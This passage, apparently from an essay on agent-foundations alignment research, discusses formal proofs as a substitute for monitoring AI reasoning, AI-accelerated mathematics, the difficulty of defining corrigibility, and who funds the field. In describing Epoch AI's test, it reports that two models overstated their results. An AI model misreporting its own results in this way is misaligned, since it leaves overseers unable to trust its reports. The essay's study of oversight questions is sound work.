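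The theory of agents offers no ready replacement for visible reasoning. Bengio and colleagues would replace the monitor with a predictor that has no goals, but their safety guarantee depends on two quantities that nobody can measure. Ordinary logic is more helpful when a model writes a program along with a machine-checkable proof that the program meets its specification, because then nobody needs to know how the model reasoned.

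### Does AI speed up the theory?

Such proofs used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs. These properties are typically narrow, such as the absence of memory errors on inputs up to a fixed size. A computer can check such a proof because a memory error has an exact definition, but there is no exact definition of deceiving a user.

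AI has also made pure mathematics much faster. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI has advanced the theory of agents too. For example, GPT-6 Astra improved one of Kosoy and Pathak's learning algorithms.

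In all these cases, people had already stated exactly what they wanted to prove. Much of the difficulty in this field is finding the right statement to prove. For example, Holtman's six requirements for corrigibility may be incomplete, and the first version of ARC's matching sampling principle had a loophole. A proof checker would not have caught either problem, because neither was an error in a proof.

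It is less clear how good AI is at this part of the work. In an online discussion of AI for agent foundations that began in March 2026, a colleague of David Lorell, who co-wrote *Natural Latents*, reported that Lorell tried to give a language model a problem about once a day. The colleague said the models were good at finding relevant known facts and writing code, and could occasionally combine a few facts into a technically dense proof. On anything new, they mostly strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. When somebody asked about newer models, the reply was that they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, and that it was too soon to judge the rest. This is one small team's experience, and models have changed quickly since.

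Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) provides firmer evidence about invention, though in a different field. Two models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method. The models could measure whether a new method worked, but researchers have no such score for a proposed definition of corrigibility.

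Faster proofs can still help people find better definitions. RESI points out that an impossibility result may show that researchers need to reformulate a problem, and that a new protocol may reveal the right concept. If a proof takes an afternoon instead of a year, a researcher can try many definitions and discard those with absurd consequences. Someone still has to recognise that a consequence is absurd and notice when a definition leaves out something important. RESI plans to use AI throughout its research, including to generate ideas and stress-test definitions, and ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible.

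### Who does this work now?

Since MIRI withdrew, the work has spread across universities, companies and small nonprofits. CHAI continues at Berkeley. Nayebi works at Carnegie Mellon University, which also has a laboratory for the foundations of cooperation between AI systems. Richens and colleagues studied world models at Google DeepMind. ARC expects to grow rapidly, according to Christiano. RESI will bring in economists and lawyers as well as mathematicians and computer scientists.

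Governments have also begun to fund alignment research. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme, among its targeted research investments. The programme supports both theoretical and experimental work.

Researchers closest to MIRI's original questions have had a harder time. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes Altair's group Dovetail, which studies the mathematics of agents to make powerful AI safer. Several former members of MIRI's team looked for support through a new network called AFFINE. According to a comment on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, AFFINE received only relatively small amounts of money, and it still looked as though the researchers would have to apply for funding individually.
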